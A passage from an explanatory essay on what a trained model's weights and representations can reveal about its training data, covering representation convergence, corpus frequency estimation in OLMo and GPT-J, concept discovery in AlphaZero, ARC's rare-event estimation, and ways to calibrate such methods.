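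They expect the structure to match the data because a network can only predict well by compressing its training data, and one good way to compress data is to represent the process that produced it. They also expect the patterns that explain most of the data to be learned first and most robustly. The results for linear networks fit this, as do studies showing that small language models learn which words follow each other before they learn longer patterns.

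Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by choosing its training data, so they need to know how a given change in the data will affect the model. The paper doesn't discuss the reverse, inferring the data from the model, but two of the problems it raises for alignment would also make that inference harder.

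Training data usually don't determine a unique solution. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well but work differently inside and behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A particular internal structure may therefore reflect the random starting weights or the training procedure. Retraining from new random weights can show which structures recur, but this requires the data, so someone who has only the finished model can't do it.

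The other is that training may favour a simpler, less accurate solution, which could leave out patterns that are present in the data. The paper explains this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models whose parameters the data don't pin down. Consider Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits $n$ examples. The support for a whole region of similar solutions depends approximately on

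$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss of the best solution in the region and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The region with the smaller value wins. A simpler but less accurate solution is therefore preferable as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\text{difference in }\lambda}{\text{difference in }\ell}$$

If learning a pattern in the data would reduce the loss by 0.01 but raise the complexity by 10, the simpler solution that ignores the pattern is favored until there are about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, not finding the pattern in the model would be no evidence that the data lacks it.

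This result concerns Bayesian learning. Ordinary training needn't behave the same way, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which it did. Small Transformers trained on regression problems first approached a simple general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training problems. So models trained on the same data can have different internal structures depending on when training stops.

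Olah's claim holds despite these objections if we read it as a claim about complete understanding. Nobody could fully understand why the hidden layer treats a canary and a salmon alike without learning something about canaries and salmon. But it doesn't follow that a few measurements of the activations are enough to reconstruct the data.

### Does agreement between models point to a shared reality?

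So far, each comparison has been between a model and its own data. The broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) treats agreement between models trained on different data as a sign that they are approaching the same model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, since both can record the same events.

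Huh and colleagues support this explanation with an argument that also uses PMI, the quantity in Levy and Goldberg's formula. Suppose the world consists of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together in time, and each event produces an observation, such as a photograph or a caption. If a network learns to distinguish observations that occur together from those that don't, then under ideal conditions the dot product of its representations of two observations equals their PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, the photographs of two events occur together as often as their captions do. The vision network and the language network therefore learn the same similarities, which are also the similarities between the events themselves.

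The argument depends on the one-to-one relation. Suppose four events produce our four earlier photographs of dogs and cats, but each caption is only "dog" or "cat". A network trained on the captions can't represent colour or location, however large it is. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words and pictures can each convey some things that are hard to convey in the other. They expect agreement only to the extent that the two kinds of data contain the same information.

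They also suggest three reasons why better models should agree more: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend towards simple solutions. To illustrate such agreement, they compared how often colours occur near each other in photographs with how language models represent colour words. The two arrangements of colours were broadly similar, and both resembled human colour perception.

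The amount of agreement depends on the measure, and the trend held up best for nearest neighbours after correction for chance. Even by that measure, Huh and colleagues found a highest overlap between vision and language models of only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this counts as strong alignment. Even if the agreement is real and growing, something other than a shared reality could have caused it. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to the models' training data, scale and objectives.

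Architecture is the easiest alternative explanation to test, because an untrained network can have the same architecture as a trained one. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions trained image models share are mostly absent from untrained ones, so architecture alone doesn't explain them. Further evidence is that word embeddings arrange the months in the same circle as large language models do, despite having no attention and no stack of layers.

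The training objective also affects the dot products. Levy and Goldberg analysed noise-contrastive estimation, another way of learning word vectors from real and fake pairs. Its best dot product is $\log P(w\mid c)-\log k$, which differs from the skip-gram result by $\log P(w)$. In the earlier example, the entry changes from 1.39 to $-3.22$ even though the text is the same, because this objective makes the dot products also reflect how common each word is. If two models share an objective, some of their agreement may therefore come from the objective. We could check this by training the same network on the same text with different objectives and seeing which similarities remain.

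Overlapping training data is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Large language models learn from much of the same public web text, and image collections such as LAION come with captions from the web. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did, and that this agreement fell after further training on image classification. This could mean that captions help a model learn about the world, but we would also expect these results if the agreement came from the captions themselves.

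A test would need text that differs from reality. Suppose thousands of stories take place in a world with ten months, and neighbouring months consistently appear together. The argument of Karkada and colleagues implies that every embedding trained on these stories should place the ten months on a circle. The models' representations would match perfectly even though no such calendar exists, so the match would be good evidence about the stories but none about the real year. The same problem arises with any false belief that is common on the web.

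If the Platonic hypothesis is correct, learning about a model's training data is even harder. Models that have converged on the same representation from different datasets no longer differ in ways that would identify those datasets. We could learn about the world from what these models share, but to learn about one model's training data, we would have to look at where its representations still differ from those of other models.

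## When can a trained model be used in place of its data?

A trained model is often easier to get than its training data. Some companies publish a model's weights but keep its training text private, and even public collections are too large for anyone to read. Whether the model can replace the data depends on the purpose. The purpose might be to learn about the training data itself, such as how often it mentions a particular person, or about the subject of the data, such as chess or chemistry. A model that generates text can also define the inputs that another system will receive, so that they can be used in calculations.

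A model can suit one of these purposes and fail at another. When a model repeats a common mistake from its training text, the repetition is useful to someone studying the text but misleading to someone studying the subject. A generator may imitate ordinary inputs almost perfectly but leave out the rare ones that a safety analysis depends on.

### Estimating facts about a corpus

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated how often terms occur in a model's training text from the way the model recalls facts. Each fact links a subject to an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation pattern at the subject's name in a middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final activation pattern, from which the model predicts the object. $F$ involves many nonlinear steps, but for some relations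 a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

$$F(s)\approx Ws+b$$

Here $W$ is the average derivative of $F$ over eight examples of the relation, multiplied by a constant. Two scores measure how good the approximation is. Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the formula gives the same object as the full model. Causality is how often the researchers can use the formula to change the model's answer to another object from the same relation, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

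They studied 24 relations in two sizes of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and in the older GPT-J, all of which have public training data. The causality score rose with how often a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together in OLMo's training text (correlation 0.82). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether a relation reached this number early or late in training made no difference in the OLMo models.

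Merullo and colleagues then predicted the counts from the scores with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested it on relations it had not been fitted to. About 70% of its predictions of how often an object occurs were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error in the natural logarithm was 2.1, so a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 8. When the random forest used only the model's accuracy and its confidence in the correct answers, a typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 67.

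The method is most useful if it works on a model whose data nobody outside the company can see. In a test of this, the random forest was fitted to one model and applied to the other, whose data was treated as unknown. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count. The last row shows the result of always predicting the average count from the first model's data.

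| Information used | Objects, GPT-J | Objects, OLMo | Subject–object pairs, GPT-J | Subject–object pairs, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-formula scores | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Confidence and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Average count | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

The method clearly helped with object counts for GPT-J, but much less for OLMo. Its percentages for pairs are high, but always predicting the average does nearly as well because pair counts are so closely clustered.

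Single predictions can be far off. For GPT-J, the method estimated that the constellation name "Boötes" occurs 974,550 times, which is 346 times the true count of 2,817. Its estimate for "Australia" was much closer, at about 3.0 million against a true count of 3.6 million. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. Someone without the data could see that those two estimates can't both be right, so testing several subjects for each object would give some idea of the error.

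Even a more accurate version would have limits. The researchers tested only terms that occurred more than once, so we don't know whether the method can distinguish a rare term from an absent one. They also scaled the predictions by the ratio of the two models' total training tokens, a number that a company may not publish. And a poor linear approximation doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though the approximation's causality was only 44% and each star and its constellation had occurred together about 21 times on average.

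### Learning about a subject from the model

Microscope AI is the idea of training a model and then studying its internals to learn about the subject it was trained on, without letting the model act in the world. Chess is a good test case because programs play far better than people, so they may have learned things that people don't know.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted from the network's activations by regression. This is encouraging for microscope AI. But human players and AlphaZero presumably arrived at the same concepts because they played the same game, so finding a human concept in a network doesn't show that the network learned from human data.

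Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't yet have. AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a clearly worse one from the same position. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the activation patterns $t$ moves into each. They then looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred continuation always scores at least as high:

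$$\min_v\|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, favours directions that involve few neurons. (Some further condition has to exclude $v=0$, which satisfies all the inequalities.)

Directions found this way aren't necessarily useful or new, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a direction only if positions illustrating it helped another AI program, which didn't yet have the concept, play such positions better. They also required it to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and compared the ranks of the resulting representations. In two late layers, the representations of AlphaZero's positions had the higher rank. As raw inputs,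 its positions had the lower rank, so the difference in those layers didn't simply come from more varied positions.

Finally, Schut and colleagues showed examples of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most players would continue attacking the black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which looks too slow but is the only way to keep the advantage. The grandmasters first tried to solve such positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better when they tried further positions.

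Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept, which seems fair. The study compared four players' scores before and after, so practice with this kind of puzzle could explain part of the improvement. Players scored points for choosing the same moves as AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard in chess because thousands of games have shown how strong the program is. In medicine or chemistry, a concept from a model would be a hypothesis that people would need new data to test.

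The chess researchers also had access to AlphaZero's games. The network helped them find patterns in those games, but the study doesn't show that the network would have been enough without the games.

### Using a generative model to define the inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which develops mathematical methods for AI safety, has a different use for generative models. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the problem of estimating how often a model $M$ does something very rare. Let $C$ be a test that returns 1 if an output has the property of interest, and let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of inputs. The goal is to estimate

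$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[C(M(x))=1\right]$$

even if this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. For an event with a probability of one in a million, 65,536 random inputs produce 0.07 examples on average, so the usual estimate would be zero.

The probability depends on $\mathcal D$, and nobody can write down the distribution of everything people will type into a language model. ARC allows any distribution that can be formally specified, including the outputs of a generative model. This has a practical advantage for importance sampling, one of the methods ARC tested. Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $q$, under which the rare event is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each input:

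$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $t$ is the rare output, $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under $\mathcal D$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a real document, $p(x)$ is unknown, but we can estimate it by multiplying the probabilities a language model assigns to each successive token.

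In ARC's experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The experiments used eight distributions in which every token is independent of the others, such as random hexadecimal digits or English words in no particular order, and models with one, two or four layers. They therefore don't test whether a generative model can replace real inputs.

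ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we understand the system well enough to know that the conditions are independent, we can multiply the probabilities and get $10^{-18}$, which would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs to measure directly. But whether the conditions are independent depends partly on the inputs. If real users sometimes send requests that cause all three at once, the true probability could be as high as $10^{-6}$. A generator that didn't reproduce this correlation could make the estimate as much as a trillion times too low.

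### Does this only move the problem?

Critics of ARC's agenda object that using a generative model only moves the difficulty to the generator. ARC wants to derive a model's behaviour from its structure, and the derivation would now have to cover the generator as well. But the generator learned from real data, so it predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, which no analysis of its weights can explain. A search for explanations might also waste most of its effort on why the generator produces certain inputs, although the system under study can work without that information. If that system can search the web or talk to people, its inputs depend on things that no formal distribution fully covers.

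One reply is that if researchers can explain a network during its training with little extra effort, they can do the same for the generator, so the generator need not make the whole scheme too demanding. This reply assumes that researchers can explain networks trained on real data, which the critics doubt.

Another reply separates facts about the data from the computation that uses them. An explanation could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack" and derive only what the network does as a result. Critics worry that this permits too much, because someone could also assume that the model always behaves well. Defenders answer that the method should give preference to simple facts. The fact about Obama takes up a tiny part of the network, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

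Supporters of the agenda concede that realistic applications can't avoid facts learned from data, and the proposed separation is still untested. Even if it works, the result will be a probability under the generator's distribution. Only a comparison with real inputs can show whether they follow that distribution.

### Different data can produce the same model

Any method for inferring data from a model has a basic limit, because different datasets can produce exactly the same weights. Linear regression is the simplest example. Suppose gradient descent fits weights $w$ to inputs $X$ and targets $y$ by reducing the squared error, using all the data at every step. With a learning rate $\eta$, each step is

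$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(X^\top Xw-X^\top y)$$

The data affect training only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. For a line through the origin with slope $w$, the points $(3,3)$ and $(4,9)$ give $X^\top X=25$ and $X^\top y=45$, and so do the points $(5,9)$ and $(0,3)$. From the same starting slope, the two datasets produce the same slope and the same error at every step, and both end at a slope of 1.8. You therefore couldn't tell them apart even from a complete record of training.

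Large networks retain much more about their data, but they must also lose a great deal. The larger OLMo model has about 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Its training text of roughly two trillion tokens, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, would take up about 4 terabytes. There are far more possible texts of this length than possible settings of the weights, so a huge number of different texts must lead to identical models. This is true even if we count only sensible texts, as long as each token adds more than about 0.06 bits of new information on average.

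A trained model tends to lose information that doesn't help with its task, because training changes the weights to reduce the loss. If medical images come from two hospitals, and the hospital has nothing to do with the diagnosis, a network that learns to diagnose needn't represent the hospital. A probe may still predict the hospital from the network's activations, because even random layers pass on much of their input. So if a probe fails, the images may still have come from more than one hospital, and if it succeeds, the network may not have learned the difference in training.

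### Simple features take up more space

Even when a network has learned two features equally well, one may be much more prominent in its representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had two outputs. One was trained to give an easy feature, the value of a single input, and the other a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new lists.

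The researchers then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from one feature at a time, and measured how much of the layer's variance each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. With these shares of variance, the easy feature would count about a hundred times as much as the hard one in linear CKA.

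The hard feature was no less important to the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the answers to the hard question, without changing the answers to the easy one, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. This took a much smaller shift than reversing the easy answers did.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check separately for each input being on without the other. These methods need different intermediate signals. Training on the hard feature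 first and also counting the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs eliminated the gap.

Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network again learned all of them perfectly. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present with probability $p$ and shifts the activations by a fixed amount adds variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. Even if both shifted the activations equally, the rare features would explain only 36% as much variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features also have an advantage because they effectively receive more updates, so the network learns them earlier.

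This makes it hard to infer how common a feature is in the data from how prominent it is in the representation. A weak signal may belong to a feature that is rare, complex, or learned late. The same uncertainty applies to the frequency estimates by Merullo and colleagues. Relations such as a country's largest city may have good linear approximations because they are common in the text, simple, or both.

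We can't correct for the bias with a general rule either, because the bias depends on the architecture. Among networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly in their last convolutional layer, while residual networks represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest feature for both to learn. In Transformers that gave several answers in sequence, the features reported first usually explained more variance near the output than those reported later.

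Comparisons between networks are also subject to these biases. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare a network that had learned both an easy and a hard task with networks that had learned only one of them. The network that had learned both looked very similar to the easy-task networks and very different from the hard-task ones. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look very similar to each other. If we compared an unfamiliar model with reference models trained on known data, we might therefore match it to the wrong data because of a simple feature that several datasets share.

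### Rare cases and later training

Rare cases are a particular problem when a generator replaces real data, because it can get them badly wrong at almost no cost to its average performance. Suppose one document in a million is of a dangerous kind, and a generator produces such documents a thousand times too rarely. If it is otherwise perfect, the excess in its average prediction loss is

$$p\ln 1000+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p/1000}\approx 5.9\,p$$

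With $p=10^{-6}$, this is about 0.000006 nats per document (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Nobody would notice such a small difference in a test of the generator's overall quality, but an estimate of how often the dangerous documents cause a failure would be a thousand times too low.

The problem gets worse when each new model learns from the outputs of the last one, an effect Shumailov and colleagues studied in 2024 as model collapse. If a kind of document has probability $p$ and we draw $n$ documents, the sample contains none of that kind with probability $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$. If $p$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, this probability is about 37%. A model that learns only from such a sample may never produce a document of the missing kind, and then neither will its successors. With the original data, we could draw another sample.

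Common sampling settings also make rare cases rarer. Many applications generate text at a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so odds of 1,000 to 1 become a million to 1. Anyone who defines an input distribution with a generator therefore has to specify its sampling settings too.

Most public chatbots have also had further training after they learned from their main text collection. In some of this training, the model receives a score $s(x)$ for each output $x$ and a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution $p$. ARC gives the general solution to this kind of problem in its work on sampling. If $T$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

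$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$$

Suppose two answers were equally common in the original text, but one scores higher by 1 and $T=0.1$. After training, the preferred answer is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as the other. An estimate of their original relative frequencies based on the chatbot's answers would be wrong by that factor, and could only be corrected by someone who knew the scores.

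Hidden layers may be a better source in this case, since the last stage of training in the *PRISM* experiments barely changed them, as measured by CKA. But CKA misses weak signals, so testing a method on open models before and after the additional training would be safer.

### How to check a method

Before applying a method for inferring training data to a model whose data are private, researchers can test it on models whose data are known. The tests below are for methods that answer a specific question, such as whether the training data included a certain kind of document or how often a term occurred.

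1. **Plant known structure.** Add features to a training set at several frequencies and levels of difficulty, then train a network and see which ones the method finds. Lampinen and colleagues' combination of easy and hard features, each common or rare, is a useful starting point. Train other networks on the same data without the planted features, to measure how often the method reports something that isn't there.
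2. **Count terms in an open corpus.** Merullo and colleagues published a program that counts how often terms occur together in the exact sequences a model trained on. It searched about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors. For the finished OLMo model, an existing index of whole documents gave similar counts, though somewhat higher because training splits long documents. Test the method on kinds of facts and on models that played no part in fitting it, and compare it with always predicting the average.
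3. **Train with several random seeds.** Features that appear with one seed and not another are weak evidence about the data. Lampinen and colleagues used 10 seeds for their basic experiment and 32 or more for many of the others. Few people can retrain a large model even once, so they may have to estimate this variation from smaller ones.
4. **Run the method on untrained networks.** In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The same result on a trained network would therefore be no evidence of learning. The other baselines described earlier are worth running too.

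We need the error rates from these tests to judge how likely a positive result is to be correct. Suppose a method detects 90% of planted features and wrongly reports 5% of absent ones. If we test many possible features and one in ten is in the data, then 9% of all tests are correct detections and 4.5% are false alarms, so a third of the positive results are wrong.

These rates apply only to models and features like the ones in the tests. A relation whose pairs occurred together 2,000 times would usually have a good linear approximation in the larger OLMo model but might not in the smaller one, which needed about 4,000. Someone who calibrated the method on the smaller model would therefore overestimate how often the pairs occurred in the larger model's data.
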